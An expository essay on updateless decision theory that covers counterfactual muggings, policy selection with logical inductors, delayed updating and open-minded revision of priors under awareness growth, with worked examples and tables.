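The essay tests this agent on a mugging that depends on a distant binary digit. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid $1 on seeing a 0. If it is 0, Omega asks for the $1. The agent is nearly certain of the digit by the time it chooses a policy. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying on 0, which costs almost nothing and earns $2. If it is 0, the agent adopts a policy of refusing. Over many digits, this earns an average of $1 per game, compared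 with 50 cents for always paying.

The agent does so well because Omega shows the simulated agent a false digit but doesn't interfere with its reasoning. The simulated agent still calculates that the digit is 1, realises that its situation is impossible, and pays. If Omega also altered the calculation, the simulated agent would believe that the digit was 0 and refuse to pay, and the real agent would get nothing.

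How much Omega would have to alter depends on how the agent thinks. A universal inductor contains traders that calculate pi by every fast method, including encrypted and error-checking ones. To deceive them all, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. If it changed only the obvious calculations, an agent that relied on those would get nothing, while an otherwise identical agent that used disguised ones would get $2. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair, because Omega rewards the details of an agent's thinking instead of its decisions.

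This helps to defend an agent that updates on its calculations, since losing an unfair game doesn't show that the agent is irrational. The defence is strongest for an agent that can calculate the digit before it chooses a policy. An agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit doesn't know how it will turn out, and still has a reason to bind itself to pay. Rivals who predict an agent by studying how it thinks may also be common, whether or not they are fair.

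The essay proposes the same dividing line that Demski and colleagues drew for the mugging with evidence. The agent updates on everything the predictor's "what if" leaves unchanged, then chooses a policy for the rest. In the essay's example, an agent can look at a clue before a mugging that costs $1 if a digit is 0 and earns $2 if it is 1. The clue is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the digit matches it 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents. Paying only when the clue is 1 is worth 62.5 cents, provided the predictor keeps the clue fixed when it imagines a different digit. This holds whether the agent observes the clue or calculates it.

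## Can the agent put off updating until later?

An agent can also choose what to update on by the age of a fact instead of its kind. Older information changes the probabilities it uses to judge policies, while recent information only affects which action its policy prescribes. An agent that waits a year before updating would pay Omega over a coin that landed this morning, but would have stopped worrying about lizards long ago. This method suits a world where most of the facts the agent shouldn't update on are recent and most of the facts it needs are old.

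### Choosing a policy with earlier beliefs

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a problem that calls for such a design. An agent that uses a logical inductor can take $5 or $10. It knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100, provided the predictor is almost certain that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

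The best policy is to take $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1, which is worth ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50. An agent that decides by its current beliefs takes $10 either way, because on a 0 there is no bonus to win, and on a 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. A UDT agent would decide using its prior, but a logical inductor has no prior of the right kind, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its first prices on evidence.

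Later that year, Demski proposed going back to an earlier stage of the inductor instead. Write P_n for the agent's beliefs after n stages of calculation. In policy selection, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) stages, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the beliefs P_f(n) to find the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
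3. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives P_n to the chosen policy, and takes the action the policy returns.

Demski suggests f(n) = log n as an example. With logarithms to base 2, the agent would use its beliefs from stage 20 to select the policy for stage 1,048,576. The inductor at stage 20 may not have assigned probabilities to any sentences about so large a number, so it estimates how each policy does across all the problems that share its stage. The policy can still respond to the details of the actual problem.

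Garrabrant's other obstacle is that the agent must learn what would happen under policies it rarely uses. An agent offered $5 or $10 may take the $5 forever because it wrongly believes that the $10 would be worthless. Traders can bet on what would happen if the agent took the $10, but the market cancels those bets whenever the agent takes the $5, so nobody loses money on the error. The usual remedy is to try each action at random now and then. In a version of Newcomb's problem, this backfires if the predictor knows only as much as the agent. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so they don't affect its prediction, and the agent learns to ignore the prediction.

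Policy selection also includes trials, but they are random only relative to the early beliefs. A predictor that has calculated for longer can foresee the trials and respond to them, which lets the agent learn what each policy is worth.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor shows the benefit. In this case, an agent loses $999,000 by working out what Newcomb's predictor has done. Suppose the predictor runs to stage 1,000 and the agent to stage 1,000,000. The agent can then repeat the predictor's calculation and see whether the closed box is full.

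Now suppose the agent selects its policy at stage 20. It can't yet repeat the predictor's calculation, but it has learned that the closed box tends to be full when its policy is to take only that box. So it adopts that policy, regardless of what it may work out later. The predictor has time to reproduce the choice, so it puts in the $1 million. At stage 1,000,000 the agent knows that the money is there, and still leaves the $1,000 in the other box.

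If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. This earns it almost $50 more on average than always taking one box.

### Too early and too late

Policy selection also handles the mugging with a digit of pi, as long as the agent can't calculate the digit by stage f(n). How well the agent does depends on where f(n) falls. Suppose its beliefs become sensible around stage 100, the predictor stops at stage 1,000, and calculating Omega's digit takes until stage 5,000.

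| Stage at which the agent selects its policy | Simulated predictor | Mugging with the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Could do anything | Could do anything |
| 500 | Takes one box | Pays |
| 2,000 | Takes both boxes | Pays |
| 50,000 | Takes both boxes | Refuses |

If the agent fixes its policy at stage 10, it relies on beliefs that may be close to arbitrary. By stage 50,000, it already knows what it should have set aside, so an agent that waits until then behaves much like an updateful one. Stage 500 works here only because I assumed that the agent forms sensible beliefs before it learns the predictor's answer.

 

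If they took until stage 3,000, no choice of f would reliably give the right answer against this predictor. Demski thinks there is a real trade-off, in which an agent that accepts muggings on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. A commenter asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide how to respond then. Demski replied that the agent's beliefs would be too poor at that point for it to recognise one.

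Sometimes the fact an agent needs to set aside is one of the first things it knows. In one of Demski's cases, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. To plant them, it has to select its policy before it knows that it exists. It can't do this at any stage if its designer has built in axioms about the agent itself.

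Another failure occurs no matter how slowly f grows. In Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses during a random trial, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross on purpose. But suppose its early beliefs included a proof that crossing leads to 0. Its policy would then be to stay, so it would cross only during a trial, and the troll would destroy the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself, so the agent concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays put. Demski offered this as a proof sketch, and Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that it works.

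### Eventual Learning and Learning-UDT

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* applies the idea of a delay to ordinary observations. Let P_0 be the agent's prior, and let P_t now be its beliefs after conditioning on everything it has observed up to time t. Demski defines two requirements:

- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f never decreases and grows without limit.
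- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under P_n.

Eventual Learning changes the decision theory. The agent replaces its prior over time, and its later decisions may contradict what P_0 recommended. Under Learning-UDT, the agent must eventually satisfy P_0, P_1, P_2 and every later prior at once. Apart from some early decisions, it is still a UDT agent with prior P_0, so P_0 must eventually recommend the same actions as the later, updated priors.

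Demski says that an agent that meets Eventual Learning and also follows UDT satisfies Learning-UDT. Read strictly, this also requires the intermediate stages of updating to agree. Recall the version of Lizard World in which the agent refuses Omega if it updates on nothing, pays if it updates on being on Earth, and refuses again if it also updates on the coin. Suppose Omega asks every week, the lizards pay $100 for each week in which the agent would refuse, and the requests begin after f has passed both observations. An agent that always refuses then follows UDT under P_0 and meets Eventual Learning, but P_1 recommends paying, which the agent never does.

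Neither definition specifies how fast the agent learns. Eventual Learning allows f(t) = t, which makes the agent fully updateful. Demski intends a slower rate, so that an agent that meets Omega repeatedly, with a new coin each time, learns to pay.

### The weekly mugging with a delay

In the weekly mugging, Omega asks for $100 every week because a single past coin toss landed heads, and would have paid $10,000 every week if it had landed tails. Suppose the agent trusts Omega from the start, sees heads in week 1, and waits 52 weeks before updating on anything. It pays every week for a year, losing $5,200. In week 53 it starts using P_1, which includes the toss, and stops paying. If the coin had landed tails, it would have received $520,000 over that year.

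Demski likes that such an agent gets some of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch, but doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. Soto objected that the agent still faces the same all-or-nothing choice at each request, which is whether to update on the toss. Before the toss, it would still gain by binding itself to pay in week 53.

The next table compares several delays. In the last column, Omega tosses a new coin each week, and the prior includes a world where lizards reward refusal enough to outweigh the expected gain from accepting the mugging. In week 10 the agent sees conclusive evidence that it isn't in that world.

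| f(t), never below zero | One old coin, no lizards | New coin each week, lizards ruled out in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| t | Never pays | Never pays |
| t − 1 | Pays in week 1 | Pays from week 11 |
| t − 52 | Pays in weeks 1 to 52 | Pays from week 62 |
| log₂ t, rounded down | Pays in week 1 | Pays from week 1,024 |
| 0 | Pays forever | Never pays |

A delay of one week looks best only because Omega asks for money in the week of the toss. If Omega showed the agent the coin two weeks before asking, the agent would refuse to pay. A delay of 52 weeks fails in the same way if Omega waits longer than a year. The logarithmic rule allows for longer gaps as the agent ages, but it also makes the agent obey the lizards for more than nineteen years after ruling them out.

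### Is any delay principled?

Demski ended the 2017 post by asking whether there is a principled way to avoid the chaos of very early beliefs without learning too much. He thought it would be surprising if there were one, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say about the question.

Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could use its beliefs from a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use its beliefs from stage f(n). With base-2 logarithms, the agent's beliefs at stage 4 would determine how it uses its beliefs from stage 20 to select the policy for stage 1,048,576. Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against harmful information but leave more to a very early stage, when the agent is foolish. Someone still has to choose how fast f should grow. Soto thinks this problem has no general solution, because "too early" just means that the agent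 hasn't updated on enough, and "too late" that it has updated on too much. We can only find out which delays tend to work in our world.

Soto is right that no delay suits every world, since Omega can always pick a fact slightly older than the delay. Some delays may still do well across a large and realistic class of worlds. Demski preferred to use human intuitions to decide what to be updateless about. An agent may hand control to beings we don't believe exist if it updates too little, or miss out on cooperation if it updates too much.

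In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor proposes that when an agent consults its early beliefs about a question of calculation, it may think for a time proportional to the length of the question. "The trillionth digit of pi" is a short question with a long calculation, so the agent remains uncertain and pays. If Omega instead uses a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, the agent sees the answer almost as soon as it understands the question, and keeps its money. This matches the common intuition that nobody should pay over the third digit of pi. Diffractor also points out an odd consequence of the rule. If Omega spends months describing the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one", the agent has time to calculate the digit and refuses to pay.

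### Limiting how much branches affect one another

The other approach keeps UDT and its original prior, but assumes that what happens in one branch depends only to a limited degree on what the agent would do in others. If this dependence is limited enough, the agent would eventually make most of its choices based on their effects in its own branch, and it would act on what it had learned without ever replacing its prior.

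Demski likens this limit to learning theory's assumption of no deadly traps. Suppose one of two doors leads to a daily reward and the other to death, and the agent can't tell which is which. An agent that opens a door may die, and one that opens neither never finds the reward, so no strategy does well in both possible worlds. Theorists therefore study sets of worlds without such doors, and ask whether an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible in each. The agent has to rely on its prior with both fatal doors and lizards, although a fatal door gives one action unlimited importance for the agent's future, while lizards can give every action on Earth great importance for a world the agent will never see.

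Diffractor tried to make the limit precise. In a five-round example, the agent sees one of two observations in each round and then takes one of two actions, and the world can react to its whole policy. There are 31 situations in which the agent might see the next observation, and about 2.1 billion policies. For every policy there is a possible world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others, so no agent can learn to do well in all these worlds.

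Diffractor's main assumption is that changing the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of an observation by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does elsewhere. This makes each probability an affine function of the policy, meaning a constant plus a separate contribution from each situation. Describing how the probabilities depend on the policy then takes 992 numbers instead of about 67 billion.

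The size of each contribution is the influence of that situation. If paying after heads raises the chance that Omega pays after tails from 0 to 1, the influence is 1. If it raises the chance from 40% to 43%, the influence is 0.03.

For any one observation, these influences add up to at most 1. Suppose that in every situation the agent takes the action that makes the observation more likely, and then switches to the opposite action everywhere. The observation's probability falls by the sum of the influences, and it can't fall by more than 1. So an observation can depend slightly on many decisions, but heavily on only a few.

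This assumption rules out lizards for whom the effect of one refusal depends on all the others. Suppose Omega will offer 1,000 separate muggings, each worth $45 to an agent that pays, and the lizards offer a reward worth $100 under the prior, but only if the agent refuses every time. An agent that chooses one response at a time, expecting to refuse in the other 999 cases, would gain $45 by paying but lose $100. It may therefore refuse every time, giving up $45,000 for $100. The assumption allows lizards who raise the chance of the reward by 0.1 percentage points for each refusal. Each refusal is then worth 10 cents, so the agent pays Omega.

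### Outgrowing early commitments

Influence also gives a rough test of whether an agent's early commitments control a decision. Let μ(h) be the prior probability of reaching situation h, and m(h) the influence of the agent's action there on some early observation. The agent mostly tries to make its present situation go well if μ(h) is larger, and mostly acts to influence that early observation if m(h) is larger.

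The prior probabilities of all the situations where m(h) is larger add up to less than the sum of their influences, which is at most 1. Under the prior, the agent therefore expects to meet at most one such situation for each early observation. But this is only an average. After ten fair coin tosses, any particular sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, so an influence of 0.01 is already about ten times larger. The protection is weakest where the prior was most mistaken, because the agent may keep deferring to its early self forever on a history that is very unlikely under the prior.

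Diffractor would like a stronger guarantee, that along every infinite history

(1/n) × Σ m(h_i) / μ(h_i) → 0

where h_i is the situation after i observations and the sum runs up to n. The share of decisions that early commitments control would then shrink towards zero. Diffractor puts this forward as a goal to prove about a design, and not as something that holds for every UDT agent.

Even with affine probabilities, choosing each action separately is not always optimal. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same as the agent's probability of fighting. The expected utility is

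0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 9/16. Diffractor proposes that the agent predict its own behaviour and take whichever action it would be better to take slightly more often. It fights if it predicts that its probability of fighting is below ¼, and plays safe if it predicts one above ¼. If the agent predicts its own behaviour well, that probability will settle near ¼.

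### A different delay for each effect

The algorithm that gives *UDT1.01* its name also replaces the single delay with a separate delay for each kind of effect. Waiting usually helps, because a later self can fit its action to more information. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs over its current ones. Diffractor argues that it will therefore come to prefer thinking longer before it decides, provided it doesn't expect its later estimates to be worse. This condition fails against a simple opponent that can see a commitment made now but cannot predict a decision made later.

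The agent accordingly relies on the most recent version of itself that could still have made a useful commitment:

- For effects on its future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its past, such as an earlier prediction of its choice, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the choice affects.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the latest beliefs it held before it knew which branch it was in.

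Another term corrects for mistakes that the earlier self expected the later self to make by overlooking the special power of early commitments. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would use everything it knew just before the coin toss, including that there were no lizards around. This is better than any fixed delay, but the agent has to know which of its decisions affect which branches.

Diffractor reports a proof that, in any situation the agent could plan for, mixing a little of this algorithm into the agent's current behaviour is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The proof needs assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong", and the algorithm did not work when Diffractor tried to run it on a logical inductor. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the sequence listed only five in December 2025.

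### What if the world doesn't respect the limit?

Reality doesn't seem to enforce any such limit, as Demski concedes for both Lizard World and the weekly mugging.

The weekly mugging even satisfies Diffractor's assumption. Omega's payment in each week after tails depends only on the agent's response in the same week after heads. The influences on each payment add up to exactly 1, but there are infinitely many payments, and a UDT agent keeps paying forever. To ensure that the agent eventually stops, one would have to assume a limit on the total influence of one branch on another, which is a much stronger claim about the world.

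Demski suspects that a limit might instead come from an agent's finite computing power, because a real agent can believe in only finitely many specific connections between branches at a time. This would be a better defence, since it relies on a fact about the agent rather than a hope about the world. But a finite agent could hold a single general belief that covers infinitely many connections, such as the belief that Omega will return every week.

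A commenter on the essay agreed that an agent cannot both learn fully and stay tied to a counterfactual world forever. The commenter proposed that the agent rely on its prior for physical facts while learning about logic, and expected a guarantee of low long-run losses to imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it. Demski also leaves open whether any prior is both broad enough for the agent to learn what problem it faces and restrained enough to satisfy Learning-UDT.

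## Can the agent change its prior without updating on evidence?

An agent that delays updating still eventually updates its prior on evidence. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) instead propose an agent that revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility the prior left out, without conditioning on what it has observed.

When an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, philosophers call this awareness growth. It can happen to any agent with limited time to think. Halfway through a board game, a player may discover a rule they had never considered. If they have already committed to a plan, they have to decide whether the commitment still holds. Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with advanced AI systems. Commitment races might push such systems to bind themselves before they have thought of the ideas of fairness that the other side in a negotiation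 might hold.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps following its original plan. This keeps it consistent, but the plan may rest on a badly incomplete understanding of the situation. The agent may even be unable to follow the plan if the new rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent asks what it should have committed to at the start, given what it now knows to be possible.

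### Revising a prior

When its awareness grows, an open-minded agent does the following:

1. It lists the possibilities it is now aware of.
2. It works out what prior it should have had over them at time 0, the point of view from which it first decided to be updateless.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior, considering only policies that match what it has actually done so far.
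4. It follows that policy until its awareness grows again.

Under the restriction in step 3, an agent that has paid Omega for ten weeks can adopt a policy of paying for ten weeks and then stopping, but not a policy of never paying.

Conditioning cannot carry out step 2 because it only rescales probabilities the agent already has. The open-minded agent instead assigns new probabilities to a longer list of possibilities.

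Awareness growth also differs from updating on a calculation. Someone who hears for the first time the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation learns of a new way the world could be, which is awareness growth. If they later follow an argument that simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else, and conclude that they are probably simulated, they change the probability of a hypothesis they already had, which is a logical update. Learning Newton's physics involves both. Few people have thought of the law that force equals mass times acceleration before they study it, but some have already imagined an object that keeps moving forever after a single push and thought it unlikely.

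Awareness growth often makes no difference to what an agent should do. A forecaster might use how often governments fell in the past to estimate the chance that one will fall, without thinking of natural disasters as a cause. If natural disasters caused some of those past falls, the estimate already accounts for them.

LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the name for partially updateless designs in general. Macé and colleagues are more specific about what may trigger a change.

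### Chicken with an unforeseen opponent

The main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. The predictor knows how Alice would respond to each move and chooses accordingly. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if both go straight and crash.

A normal predictor dares if Alice would yield, and swerves if she would dare. If all predictors are normal, Alice should always dare, because the predictor will then swerve and she will get 0. A policy of yielding to a dare would get her −1.

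A crazy predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. It might enjoy crashes, or it might have misjudged her. In a more realistic negotiation, the same role could fall to someone who has committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth

p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

Yielding to a dare is worth −1 against either type, so Alice should yield if p is above 1/10.

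Now suppose that the crazy type has never occurred to Alice. She adopts a policy of always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but the predictor dares. Her prior ruled this out, so she looks for an explanation and thinks of the crazy type. (She might instead have suspected that she had misperceived the predictor's move, but Macé and colleagues set this aside.) If Alice is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given the crazy type before the game began, and yields if the answer is above 1/10.

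Alice doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about its type. An updateful Alice yields to any predictor who dares, however small p was, so normal predictors always dare. The table gives the expected value of each way of deciding, calculated from the prior Alice should have had.

| How Alice decides | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −0.5 | −2 | −5 |
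| Open-minded | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice never does worse than the other two, but this is partly because the results in the table are calculated with the same p that she used to choose her policy. Her decision can also look terrible once she is in the game. If p is 5%, she plans to dare, and a normal predictor would foresee this and swerve. When she sees the predictor dare, she can infer that it is crazy, but she still dares and crashes when she could have swerved. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to take the box with MacAskill's bomb will object to this too.

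### Can others exploit an open mind?

If p is 20%, a normal predictor can exploit Alice. It foresees that a dare will make her think of the crazy type and yield, so it dares. It would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Alice therefore gets −1 when she could have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if this can happen to it. Some type of opponent must do best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new policy must do worse against that type than its old one would have done. They define two kinds of open-minded agent, which respond differently to this danger:

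- **Ex-ante optimal:** the agent always switches to the best available policy under its revised prior. *Ex ante* means "beforehand", because the agent judges policies from the point of view of time 0.
- **Unexploitable:** the agent does the same unless switching would make it exploitable. In that case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

In Chicken, the only unexploitable policy is to dare every time, so the unexploitable Alice plays the same way as the closed-minded one. If p is above 1/10, daring every time is not optimal under her revised prior, so no policy is both optimal and unexploitable. The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the opponent's favour, and the change makes the agent do worse against that opponent but better on average across all the possible worlds.

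Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Yielding is also better on average when p is 20%. Alice loses 1 by yielding to the 80% of predictors who are normal and gains 9 by yielding to the 20% who are crazy, which is an average loss of 0.8 against an average gain of 1.8. If she had known about both types from the start, she would still have chosen to yield, and normal predictors would still have dared her. Her open-mindedness therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

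One commenter thought this left the commitment race unsolved, because agents could race to behave in crazy ways so that others would think of crazy types, revise their priors, and give in. The reply was that an opponent can profit only by making the agent aware of something it would have wanted to consider from the start. An open-minded agent also has less reason to stop thinking early, since discovering a new possibility only brings it closer to the policy it would have chosen with full awareness.

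That reply works only if Alice can take the idea from the predictor's behaviour without treating the behaviour as evidence. She has to estimate how common crazy predictors are as if she had not just seen one. If a display of recklessness raises her estimate from 5% to 15%, she yields, and the predictor has gained by influencing her probabilities, as it would against an updateful agent. The commenter also doubted that anyone can cleanly remove their evidence from their beliefs to reconstruct a prior.

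Another unsettled question is whether an open-minded agent would want to stay that way. Macé and colleagues think it would rewrite itself to be closed-minded only if at least one of three reasons applies. Revising priors may take too much computation. The agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or others may treat a closed-minded agent differently, perhaps because they find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take its commitments more seriously. The last reason seems likely to apply often in the strategic situations the theory is meant for.

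### Keeping the old proportions

Alice's decision depends on whether p is above 1/10, so she needs some way to set it. Macé and colleagues assume that a separate theory will supply the prior. They give the principle of indifference as an example, which they admit is unrealistic. It assigns every possibility the same probability, so it would set p at one half. A slightly more realistic approach would be for Alice to consider the evolutionary processes that shape her opponents, and how often these would produce a preference for crashing.

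The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two basic propositions A and B that the agent already had in mind, that cannot both be true, and that both had some probability. If P is the old distribution and P⁺ the new one, then

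P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a cinema is showing a foreign film, and you think it is twice as likely to be in German as in French. You have assumed it must be a thriller or a comedy, but then realise it could be a drama. Under the rule, you should still think German twice as likely as French. This is like conditioning in reverse, because the agent adds possibilities instead of removing them and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones.

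The rule doesn't help Alice, because she had only one type of predictor in mind. She therefore has no proportions to preserve, and any value of p is consistent with the rule. Even when the rule does apply, it can give the wrong answer, as *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) shows with a pair of examples.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that coins of this kind always have a lion on the tails side. Then you learn that some have Stonehenge instead. The table gives reasonable, illustrative probabilities for each case.

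| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord ½, Bob ½ | Landlord ⅓, Bob ⅓, other tenant ⅓ |
| Result of the toss | Heads ½, lion ½ | Heads ½, lion ⅖, Stonehenge ⅒ |

In the singer case, you keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises from ½ to ⅔. In the coin case, you keep heads and tails equally likely, and the lion becomes less likely than heads. Preserving both proportions in either case would give the new possibility a probability of zero. Yet the two cases begin with the same probabilities and logical relations. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism seems to get both right.

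Another problem, according to Steele and Stefánsson, is that a new possibility can favour one old hypothesis over another. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which makes an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth changes how the old propositions relate to one another, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't.

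The surprise party is a weaker objection to using reverse Bayesianism for an open-minded prior, because that prior comes before the evidence. Suppose your prior is 10% for an affair and 90% for friendship, and you would expect to see a secret visit half the time if there were an affair but only 1% of the time if they were just friends. After the visit, the probability of an affair is about 85%. Once you think of the party, you might raise the 1% to 10%, and the probability of an affair drops to about 36%. The prior ratio of affair to friendship is still one to nine. An agent that keeps its prior separate from its evidence could therefore follow reverse Bayesianism here and reach a sensible conclusion. But this doesn't help with Mahtani's coin, where the problem is in the prior itself.

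### How much does rationality require?

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, looks for a rule by taking six arguments for conditioning on evidence and applying them to awareness growth. For evidence, all six support the same rule. For awareness growth, they support three different ones:

- **Anything Goes** puts no limits on the new probabilities. It is all that remains of arguments that compare plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected utility. An agent cannot calculate the expected utility of a plan for responding to ideas it has not had, because listing those ideas would mean already having them.
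- **The Weak Reflection Principle** requires an agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of the ones it might later adopt. This rules out very little. A jump from 50% to 90% is acceptable if some other discovery would have caused a jump to 10%.
- **Conservatism** requires an agent to keep its old probabilities when it merely divides an old possibility into finer ones. The argument for it uses the old probabilities to judge the new ones, and the old ones rate themselves best.

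Pettigrew thinks conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give liberal, centrist and conservative a probability of ⅓ each. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of ¼, because that is what you would have done if you had known about them from the start. Your probability that Jan is a liberal rises from ⅓ to ½, which violates both conservatism and reverse Bayesianism.

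In Pettigrew's view, the arguments for conservatism work only while the old probabilities keep their authority. He assumes that the same evidence can permit more than one set of beliefs. Your beliefs therefore have authority over you only because you see the world through them, and a new idea can make you abandon them. This typically happens when you ask what probabilities you would have started with if you had thought of the idea at the outset, and realise that they would have been different. Macé and colleagues' agent asks almost the same question. But Pettigrew is describing when people abandon their beliefs, and holds that no norm determines when they should.

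The freedom to choose any value of p is a problem for Alice. If she applies the principle of indifference to two types of predictor, p is ½ and she yields, but if she first divides normal predictors into ten kinds, p is 1/11 and she dares. An updateful agent can often correct an odd prior by updating on evidence, but Alice has to act on p without correcting it this way. She also chooses p after she has seen the predictor dare, and a high value would give her an excuse to yield. If rationality permits any value, a predictor has little reason to expect her to choose one below 1/10.

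Alice could avoid this by settling in advance on principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities. Macé and colleagues find this approach attractive, although they would let an agent revise its principles as it reflects, and they are not sure that any reasonable principles exist. Philosophers who believe that each body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities would have less difficulty finding such principles. Some of them recommend the least opinionated distribution that fits the evidence, a rule that gives a prior for any list without using the agent's earlier beliefs. This rule would stop Alice from choosing p to suit herself, but the result would still depend on how she describes the possibilities.

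### Leaving room for something else

The alternative is to leave space in the prior for possibilities the agent has not thought of. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that standard Bayesian theory already requires this. Suppose you receive a wrapped book and wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Your probabilities have to cover every possibility, so they must include a catch-all proposition, "it is something else". If you then think of short stories, you divide "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller catch-all. The probabilities of a novel and of poems can stay the same. On this view, all awareness growth consists of drawing finer distinctions within a fixed space of possibilities.

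Critics of catch-alls say that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a proposition whose content they cannot specify. De Canson replies that people often know enough about such a proposition to judge how likely it is. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. Physicists who know how often their predecessors' theories failed may have good reason to expect that nobody has yet proposed the right theory. Ordinary propositions can also be hard to judge, as when you have no idea whether your friend prefers novels or poems.

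A catch-all would give Alice some protection. Suppose she reserves 30% of her probability for types of predictor she hasn't thought of, and guesses that half of those would dare whatever her policy. Always daring is then worth −10 × 0.15 = −1.5, so she plans to yield before she has imagined a crazy predictor. If she reserves only 5%, she plans to dare. When she later thinks of the crazy type, she has to take its probability from that 5%, so p stays below 1/10 and she still dares.

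An updateless agent with a catch-all could therefore keep the same prior and just describe it in more detail, but it could never correct a catch-all that was too small. An open-minded agent could decide that it should have reserved 30% instead of 5%, though it would again need a reason for choosing that figure. The catch-all can help the agent avoid a rash commitment, but the agent still has to decide whether to judge its policy by its original prior or by the one it would now choose.

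De Canson also considers an agent that is convinced its list is complete. It has no catch-all to divide, so this account of awareness growth doesn't apply to it. In de Canson's view this is an old problem, because standard theory already requires agents to recognise every necessary truth, which real agents don't. But Alice starts in this position, because she is certain that the predictor will swerve. Standard theory implies that she should not have been so sure, but it doesn't specify what she should do once she finds out.

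Mahtani suggests that agents may have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you meet another tenant in Bob's flat, a possibility you had never consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised if the flat looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned another tenant. This difference is hard to explain if you had no attitude to the possibility beforehand. In such cases, an agent that seems to be inventing a new prior may partly be finding out what its prior was.

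### Learning which prior is correct

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* applies this kind of uncertainty to the prior as a whole. Demski imagines that we have found the correct human utility function, can build an AI that follows UDT, and only have to choose its prior. His imaginary opponent, who defends UDT, wants to use our own prior, because a broader one would make the AI sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse trades we would endorse, such as paying Omega.

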